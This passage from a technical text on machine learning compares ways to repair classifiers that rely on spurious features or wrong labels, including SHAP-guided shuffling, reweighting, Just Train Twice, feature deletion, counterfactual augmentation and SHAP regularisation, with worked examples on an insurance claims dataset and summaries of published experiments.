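The most important check is a control that shuffles randomly chosen features in randomly chosen training cases, changing as many values in as many cases as the SHAP-guided shuffling does. If macro-F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.60 with the selected patterns and to 0.59 with random ones, the benefit would come from the added noise or the retraining, and the SHAP explanations would be unnecessary. If random shuffling left the score at 0.45, the improvement would come from the selected patterns. The control takes little extra work because the rest of the procedure stays the same, but it needs many runs because each random choice gives a different result.

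Musabayli's thesis on the earlier, manual version comes closest to such a control. Randomising the questionnaire pattern from the false negatives changed the decision tree's scores, while randomising a pattern typical of true positives, in which the second event was a low insurance check, changed none of them. This fits the idea that the choice of pattern matters, but the test covered only one tree and one pattern of each kind. The second result is also a little strange, because randomising the low insurance check should have lowered the scores if the tree had relied on it for its correct predictions. The tree probably didn't use that value much, in which case the test compared a feature the tree used with one it didn't.

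The second missing comparison is across repeated splits. Rizzi and colleagues report only one split of each log into four parts, and a different split would give different scores. With the 44 test cases of the Production log, a classifier that is right 70% of the time has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Comparing two classifiers on the same cases is more precise, but still not precise enough. Suppose they disagree on six of the 44 cases and the new one is right on five of these. Its accuracy is 9 points higher, yet if the two were equally accurate, the new one would still be right on at least five of six such cases 11% of the time. Repeating the whole experiment on, say, 30 splits would show how often the repair helps and by how much. Each repetition has to include the search for patterns, because the feedback set changes with the split.

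The third comparison is with a classifier that also trains on the feedback cases. The repair uses these cases, 16% of the labelled data, only to find errors. Adding them to the training set would make it a third larger, and more data often improves a classifier without any analysis of its mistakes. On the real logs, the repair has to outperform this classifier to justify holding the cases back from training.

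For the planted errors, shuffling and adding a feedback set might work better together than separately. In the example with 400 mislabelled Silver customers, a feedback set of 768 claims would contain about 133 young Silver customers with correct, negative labels. Adding them to the unshuffled data leaves 400 of 533 (75%) labelled positive, so the classifier would still make the error. Adding them after one pass of shuffling leaves 100 of 233 (43%) labelled positive, so the classifier would predict "negative".

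An even simpler alternative in the planted tests is to discard the training set and train on the feedback set alone. For the Silver error, the feedback set contains 768 correctly labeled claims, about 200 of them positive, and the true rule has two conditions, so a random forest should learn it easily. The planted tests are good evidence that the procedure can locate a known error, but a developer who had a set of trustworthy labels and knew that the others were faulty would have better options than shuffling.

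### Other versions and replications

The experiments used only random forests and SHAP. A neural network or a linear model might react differently to the same altered data, because the repair depends heavily on how a classifier treats small groups.

The other versions also report higher accuracy but add little detail. In 2020, Rizzi and colleagues tested the manual procedure on synthetic and real logs and concluded that reducing the impact of the selected features increases accuracy. *Explain, adapt, retrain*, the peer-reviewed successor to the 2023 preprint, reports that the automated pipeline improves accuracy on several real data sets. The same research group produced all of this work, including Musabayli's thesis, and no one else seems to have published a replication.

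## Reweighting, removing features and other repairs

In the paper claims example, shuffling left the false link almost intact. A developer who has identified a spurious feature can also change how much each case counts, drop the feature, collect more cases or alter the training objective.

### Reweighting

Reweighting leaves every record as it is and makes some cases count more than others during training. Let s be the value of the spurious feature in a case and y its label. A common choice of weight, which Kamiran and Calders proposed for removing discrimination from training data, is

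w = P(s) P(y) / P(s, y)

The numerator is the share of cases that would have this combination of feature and label if the two were independent. The denominator is the share that do have it. Combinations that are too common therefore get a weight below 1, and those that are too rare get a weight above 1.

Suppose that a training set has 1,000 cases, half of them positive, and that half have the feature:

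| Combination | Cases | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present, positive | 450 | 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 | 250 |
| Feature present, negative | 50 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Feature absent, positive | 50 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 250 |
| Feature absent, negative | 450 | 0.25/0.45 = 0.56 | 250 |

Before reweighting, 90% of the cases with the feature are positive, compared with 10% of those without it. Afterwards, both shares are 50%, so the feature no longer predicts the label on its own. Most learning algorithms accept case weights and multiply each case's loss by its weight.

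Reweighting reduces precision, because half of the total weight is now on 100 cases. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², measures this loss. Here it is 1,000²/(900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360, so an average over the weighted cases is about as precise as an average over 360 equally weighted ones. The loss grows quickly as the link gets stronger. With counts of 490, 10, 10 and 490, the large weight would be 25 and the effective sample size only 78.

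The formula gives the 40 negative paper claims a weight of 5.3 and the 360 positive ones a weight of 0.52. Both channels then have a positive share of 47%, the same as after permuting the whole column, but reweighting doesn't change any records. The effective sample size is about 830 out of 1,400.

The formula cannot repair the Silver error because all 400 young Silver customers in the training data have positive labels, so there are no negative cases to give more weight. If the formula ignored age, it would raise the weight of older Silver customers, who have negative labels, until the share of positive labels among all Silver customers was average. But in a tree that splits on age, the young Silver customers would still all have positive labels.

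Correctly labelled cases from the feedback set could fill the gap. In the earlier calculation, adding 133 young Silver customers from that set to the unshuffled data left 400 of 533 (75%) positive. If each of the 133 had a weight of 4, they would count as 532 customers, and the positive share would fall to 43%.

### When the link is real

The formula makes a feature independent of the label even when the link between them is real. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured what happens in that case. They simulated people in two groups whose true risk of an event, such as an illness, differed slightly. The majority had a risk of 10%. The minority, 20% of the people, had a risk of 7% in one version and 13.5% in another. Other versions had groups of equal size or equal risk. They ran each version 3,000 times, with 7,000 training and 3,000 test cases,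 and trained six types of classifier with and without weights.

With logistic regression, the share of true cases that the classifier missed in the minority changed as follows:

- When the minority had the lower risk, its miss rate fell by 11.2 percentage points.
- When the minority had the higher risk, its miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. That is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group.

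In the second version, the gap between the two groups' miss rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but about three-quarters of the reduction came from a rise in the minority's miss rate. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it alone would not have revealed this.

The direction and size of the change follow from the weights. For a logistic regression that uses group membership, reweighting shifts each group's predicted log-odds by

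logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | group)

where logit converts a probability to log-odds. The overall risk in the second version is 10.7%, close to the majority's 10%, so the majority's log-odds rise by only 0.07, while the minority's fall by 0.26. A small group moves furthest because it contributes least to the overall average.

The other classifiers showed the same pattern, with the minority's miss rate rising by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Reweighting widened the decision tree's gap between the groups from 0.3 to 4.3 points.

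This shows the harm of treating a genuine feature as spurious. It is not evidence against reweighting a feature that really is spurious, because the difference in risk held equally in the test cases. A developer should therefore check that the feature's link to the outcome fails in new data before computing any weights, and compare error rates for each group afterwards. Ionescu and colleagues also describe a case where reweighting may help even though the true risks differ. If doctors screen one group less often for depression after childbirth, its recorded risk is too low, and raising its predictions could partly correct the error.

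### Upweighting the errors

The weights above require the developer to name the spurious feature. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, does without a name:

1. Train a first classifier in the usual way.
2. Find the training cases that it gets wrong.
3. Multiply the weight of those cases by a fixed factor and train a second classifier.

In the example with 1,000 cases, a first classifier that relies on the spurious feature misclassifies exactly the 100 exceptions. Weighting these 9 times as heavily as the other cases gives the same balance as the formula, since 5/0.56 ≈ 9.

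Mislabelled cases also show up as errors. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, spread evenly. The first classifier now misclassifies 98 genuine exceptions and 18 mislabelled cases. Upweighting these errors by a factor of 9 raises the share of the total weight on wrong labels from 2% to 8.5%. The formula would raise that share nearly as much, because the same 18 cases fall into the rare combinations. But JTT also upweights wrong labels that have nothing to do with the spurious feature.

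JTT has the same problem with cases that are simply hard to predict. Of the 40 claims with a complex check, 18 are positive, so a sensible classifier predicts "negative" for all 40 and makes 18 errors. JTT multiplies the weight of those 18, and any factor above 1.22 makes them outweigh the 22 negative claims. The second classifier would then predict "positive" for all 40 and make 22 errors.

JTT would also miss all the Silver customers, because it looks for errors in the training data. Applying the same idea to a feedback set with correct labels would avoid this.

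Ghosh, Xie and Kuznetsov (2024), in *Distributionally robust self-supervised learning for tabular data*, adapted JTT to an earlier stage of training, in which a neural network learns to fill in hidden values in a table. They trained one specialised network per categorical feature, upweighting the cases where the original network had filled in that feature's value wrongly. For comparison, they also trained specialised networks on data in which every value of the feature was fairly represented. A classifier then used the networks' internal representations to predict the label. The balanced version did better than JTT, and its AUROC was higher than that of ordinary training by 14% on a bank's marketing data and 25% on census data. This suggests that balancing a feature's values may work better than upweighting errors, but the researchers did not plant a spurious feature, so the gain may have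 another cause.

Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Score-Based Reweighting for Robust Classification on Imbalanced Tabular Data*, also object to upweighting errors, because it does not balance the overall distribution of the features. They use a generative model that learns the joint distribution of features and labels. For each case, the model gives a score vector that points towards denser data. They compare each case's vector with those of its neighbours to estimate how dense the data are around it, and give more weight to cases in sparse regions. They report better performance on several tabular data sets when the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

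This method doesn't need a named feature or a first round of errors. It should find the two groups of 50 exceptions in the example, because they are rare combinations of feature and label. However, it can also pick out mislabelled cases, which are rare combinations too. Like any other reweighting, it cannot increase the weight of cases that are missing from the training data.

### Groups with only eight cases

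Reweighting can make a small group count for more, but it doesn't add variety to the group. A group here is a combination of class and spurious feature, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark. Delzer and Bender tested repairs on data with this problem, running nine tests on five image data sets, four of them in two versions. Eight of the tests used 800 training images, and in these the spurious feature matched the class so closely that the smallest groups had 8 training images and 2 validation images each.

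The table shows their results averaged over the nine tests. The score is the mean of the accuracies in the four groups, so a classifier that relies only on the spurious feature scores about 50%.

| Repair | What it does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the network's last layer on equally many images from each group | 68.8% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with a high loss | 71.3% |
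| P-ClArC | Removes the spurious feature from the network's internal representation | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises the network for responding to the spurious feature | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds altered images with labels from a teacher | 84.1% |

The two methods based on balancing or weighting groups came last. One reason is that in seven of the nine tests the original network already classified every training image correctly, including the 8 exceptions, which it had memorised. Giving an image more weight changes very little when its loss is almost zero. JTT would have had no errors to use in those seven tests unless its first classifier was deliberately weak. The balancing method did much better on the one data set with larger groups, images of ovarian follicles, where it had 93 images per group and raised the score from 72.5% to 82.7%. It was at a disadvantage in every test, because its inventors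 recommend using images that the network has not trained on, and Delzer and Bender reused training images to keep the comparison fair.

CFKD (Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation) changes an image until the classifier's decision flips. A teacher then determines whether the true class has also changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. In the experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. This network gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked.

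CFKD can work even when a group is empty, so the idea suits the Silver error. One could take a young Regular customer with a negative claim and change the type to Silver. The classifier's prediction flips to "positive", an expert says the claim would still be negative, and the training data gain a young Silver customer with a negative label. Doing this for all 400 young Regular and 400 young VIP customers would reduce the positive share among young Silver customers from 100% to 33%.

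The other four methods require a group label for each image. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with groups they had found by clustering explanations of the network's predictions, a technique called SpRAy. SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the spurious feature was the brightness of the background, but it gave no usable groups for four of the nine tests. Sometimes the clusters reflected something else, such as a black bar across a few of the images.

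A repair can do harm when it relies on the wrong groups. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC raised the score to 79.8% with the true groups but lowered it to 68.8% with the groups found by clustering. The researchers also had no reliable way to choose settings, because each small group had only two validation images.

### Removing the feature

Deleting a column is the simplest repair and guarantees that the classifier will not use that column. Whether accuracy improves depends on the remaining columns.

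Kılıç and Şengül (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Feature Selection for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a random forest and an XGBoost classifier on one collection of network traffic and tested them on another, recorded a year later. The classifiers used 80 features to sort connections into harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. Both were nearly perfect within the first collection, but on the second, macro-F1 fell to 0.127 for the random forest and 0.119 for XGBoost. The researchers then retrained the classifiers on only the features with the largest average absolute SHAP values.

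| Features for the random forest | Macro-F1 on the second collection |
|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.1273 |
| 20 chosen by hand | 0.1223 |
| Top 20 by SHAP | 0.1663 |
| 10 that are in the top 20 for both classifiers | 0.1653 |
| Top 20 by SHAP, without the port numbers | 0.2079 |

For XGBoost, no selection improved on the original 0.119.

The gains are real, but the starting scores were very low. If about 83% of the connections are harmless, as the accuracy of the original classifiers suggests, a classifier that labelled every connection harmless would have a macro-F1 of about 0.11. Even at a macro-F1 of 0.2079, the average F1 over the seven kinds of attack is only about 0.1. Kılıç and Şengül also used a single random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

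SHAP ranked the port numbers among the most important features, so selecting the top 20 features by SHAP kept them, but removing them improved the score further. Selecting the top 20 removes features that the classifier hardly uses, which may reduce noise, but it does not target spurious ones. To identify the port numbers as spurious, someone had to suspect that they reflect how a particular network is set up.

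When only one value is misleading, as with Silver, merging values is a milder option than deleting the column. If Regular, Silver and VIP became a single type called "other", 400 of the 1,200 young customers with that type (33%) would have positive labels, and the classifier would correctly predict "negative" for them. Permuting customer type among the unprotected customers gives the same share, but merging avoids random changes. The developer has to apply the same merger to new claims, and merging discards any real differences between the three types.

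### Other features with the same signal

After a feature is deleted, a classifier can still get much of the same information from features that correlate with it. The extreme case is the card code, which duplicates customer type, but an imperfect copy often provides enough of the information.

In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, 90% of those with the spurious feature are positive. If another column matches the feature in 90% of cases, whatever the label, then after the developer deletes the feature, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the cases marked in that column are still positive. With three such columns that err independently, a majority vote recovers the deleted feature in 97% of cases, and 88% of the cases marked by the vote are positive. The classifier therefore keeps almost all of the false link, but SHAP now spreads the credit over three columns, and possibly none of them stands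 out.

A developer can test whether the remaining features still carry the deleted feature's information by training a second model to predict the deleted feature from them. If the second model predicts it accurately, deletion alone will probably not be enough to stop the classifier from using that information.

Reweighting has an advantage here if the other columns are connected to the label only through the spurious feature, because making the feature independent of the label then makes those columns independent of the label too. The independence does not hold for a column that also has its own link to the label. The developer can compute the weights from the spurious feature and then delete it. Ionescu and colleagues warn that reweighting may act differently when a classifier does not receive group membership and the group difference reaches it through correlated features, which their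 simulations did not include.

### Collecting cases where the errors are

New cases with correct labels can show the classifier that a link is false. Suzuki, Iwashita and colleagues (2023), in *Rule Mining for Correcting Classification Models*, developed a way to decide which cases to collect. Their algorithm searches for correction rules of the form X → δ, where X is a set of feature values and δ is a number to add to the classifier's score whenever a case matches X. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score above zero means "positive". Two measures describe a rule that lowers scores:

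- Support is the share of all false positives that the rule turns into correct predictions.
- Confidence is the share of changed predictions that become correct.

In the earlier feedback set with 60 false positives, 57 of the positive predictions were for Silver customers under 60, and 52 of these were wrong. A rule that reverses all 57 has a support of 52/60 = 0.87 and a confidence of 52/57 = 0.91. A developer can apply such a rule to the classifier's output without retraining, but the classifier itself remains faulty.

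To test data collection, Suzuki and colleagues trained four types of classifier on only 100 cases and mined rules from another 500. They then retrained the classifiers on these 600 cases plus 500 more. For each method of finding rules, they chose the extra cases by taking 50 that matched each of ten rules. For comparison, they also retrained with extra cases picked at random. They repeated this for ten splits of four data sets.

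Collecting by correction rule improved accuracy on three data sets, covering incomes, telescope observations and power grid stability. On the fourth, FICO, which records whether people are at risk of defaulting on a loan, the classifiers improved more when the collection method was closer to random. The researchers suspect that errors on FICO were so widespread that concentrating on a few groups left most of them unaddressed. If a classifier's error patterns all have low M-scores, its errors may be similarly widespread, and the developer should probably collect at random.

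These classifiers had 100 training cases and mostly suffered from a lack of data, so the experiment provides less evidence about false links. To fix the Silver error by adding data, the developer would need more than 400 new young Silver customers to outnumber the mislabelled ones. Otherwise, the developer would have to correct or remove the old labels. Adding cases from one group also changes how common that group is in the training data, which can distort the predicted probabilities.

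### Penalising explanations during training

All the repairs above except Group DRO and the two ClArC methods change the data or the classifier's output. Another approach adds a penalty to the training objective. Saadallah (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Regularization in Machine Learning Models*, uses

total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × entropy + λ₂ × instability

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. To compute the entropy, divide each absolute SHAP value by their sum for that case, so that the shares p add up to 1, and take −Σ p ln p. It is high when many features share the credit and zero when one feature has it all. The instability term is the average difference between the SHAP values of two cases. Saadallah describes it as a comparison of similar cases, but the formula includes all pairs, so it also penalises a classifier for having different reasons in very different cases.

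On average across five classification data sets, the penalties raised the F1 of LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, from 0.914 to 0.921 and its AUROC from 0.959 to 0.964. The average entropy fell from 1.83 to 1.65. The measured stability of the explanations, which one of the penalties should have improved, fell slightly.

Saadallah concludes that the method reduces overfitting to spurious correlations, but none of the experiments included a known spurious feature or a change in the data. The entropy penalty could even increase this overfitting, because it is lowest when a classifier relies on a single feature, even a spurious one such as the desert behind a camel. For the 45-year-old Silver customer with SHAP values of 0.40 and 0.20, the entropy is 0.64, but it would be zero if the classifier ignored age and relied on customer type alone.

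Penalising the SHAP values of one named feature would make more sense for this purpose. Delzer and Bender describe a method for images, Right for the Right Reasons, that works this way, penalising attributions in regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. In tabular data, the penalty would also need to cover copies of the feature, such as the card code.

### Replacing values with those of a similar case

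Shuffling picks its replacement values at random. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, takes them from similar real cases instead. The method is meant to make classifiers treat people more alike across groups, such as men and women, and it starts from a measure called discriminative risk:

DR = |f(x, A = 0) − f(x, A = 1)|

This is the change in the prediction when one alters a person's group A and leaves everything else as it was. FairSHAP then works in four steps:

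1. Match each training case with the most similar case from the other group that has the same label.
2. Divide the difference in DR between the two cases among their features, using Shapley values.
3. Wherever a feature's value is at least 0.05, replace it with the partner's.
4. Do the same in the other direction and train a new classifier on the altered data.

Because Shapley values are additive, the replacements reduce a case's DR by the sum of their Shapley values, apart from a correction for interactions between features. Bian reports that FairSHAP matched or beat other methods on several fairness measures while changing less of the data.

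Here SHAP divides up a quantity the developer wants to reduce, rather than the prediction, as it does when explaining errors. DR would be a good test of whether the insurance classifier relies on Silver, but the repair would not correct the error. If A records whether a customer is Silver, a young Silver customer with a positive label can only match a young Gold one. Both are under 60 and the classifier uses nothing else, so they have the same DR and there is nothing to replace. Matching by label also assumes that the labels are right. Like reweighting, the method makes a classifier less sensitive to group membership even when the group is genuinely linked to the outcome.

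### An example with images

*AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses explanations to repair an image classifier, with a user deciding which features are wrong. The tool weights the network's internal description of each image by a heatmap of the regions that mattered, then clusters the results, which groups images together if the network used similar content in similar ways. The user sees a summary picture of each cluster and marks some clusters as relying on the right or the wrong features. An algorithm extends these marks to neighbouring clusters. The tool then adds random noise to the highlighted regions of images in the faulty clusters and retrains the network. The noise scrambles the misleading content but leaves the label unchanged, much as shuffling a feature's values does in a table.

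The researchers tested it on Waterbirds, a data set whose training pictures show 95% of waterbirds against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Experts marked six of the 46 clusters as faulty.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise on the background | Accuracy with noise on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.7% | 83.0% | 82.8% |
| Repaired, marked clusters only | 89.6% | 86.4% | 79.8% |
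| Repaired, marks extended to neighbours | 90.4% | 87.4% | 77.9% |

The repaired classifiers lose more accuracy when noise covers the bird, which suggests that they rely on the bird more. The middle column makes them look slightly better than they are, because they were trained on images with the same kind of noise, but their accuracy on clean images rose as well. Clustering may have worked better here than in Delzer and Bender's tests because about 240 of the 4,795 training images broke the pattern, compared with 8 or 16 of 800. The experts also knew beforehand that the backgrounds were misleading, although they tried to work as if they did not.

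In a second test, a hair-colour classifier was 98% accurate, but in some clusters where it made no errors it relied on mouths and eyes. Among its false negatives, the experts found pictures mislabelled as showing grey hair. Those pictures need to be relabelled rather than repaired with noise.

### Choosing a repair

The repairs differ in what the developer must already know. The table also includes shuffling and the correction of labels, which earlier sections describe.

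| Repair | What the developer must know | What changes | How it can do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | The error patterns and the patterns to protect | Feature values in some training cases | Leaves the link among unchanged cases; gives other values wrong labels |
| Correcting labels | Which labels are wrong | Labels | A broad rule may relabel correct cases |
| Reweighting by formula | The spurious feature | The weight of each case | Raises error rates if the link is real; magnifies wrong labels in rare combinations |
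| Just Train Twice | Nothing about the feature | The weight of misclassified training cases | Upweights wrong labels and unpredictable cases |
| Reweighting sparse regions | Nothing about the feature | The weight of unusual cases | May upweight wrong labels and irrelevant rarities |
| Deleting the feature | The spurious feature and its close copies | The columns of the table | Loses useful values; other columns may carry the same signal |
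| Merging values | The misleading value and which others to treat like it | The categories of one column | Hides real differences between the merged values |
| Adding altered cases (CFKD) | The true label of each altered case | The number and variety of training cases | Teaches the teacher's mistakes; may create impossible cases |
| Collecting cases by rule | Where the errors are | The number of training cases in some groups | Neglects errors elsewhere; distorts how common the groups are |
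| Penalising SHAP values | The spurious feature, for a targeted penalty | The training objective | A general penalty may reward reliance on one spurious feature |
| Matching across groups (FairSHAP) | The group that should not matter | Feature values in some training cases | Weakens genuine links; relies on correct labels |
| Adding noise to images | Which clusters rely on the wrong region | Parts of the training images | Destroys useful content if the heatmap or the judgement is wrong |
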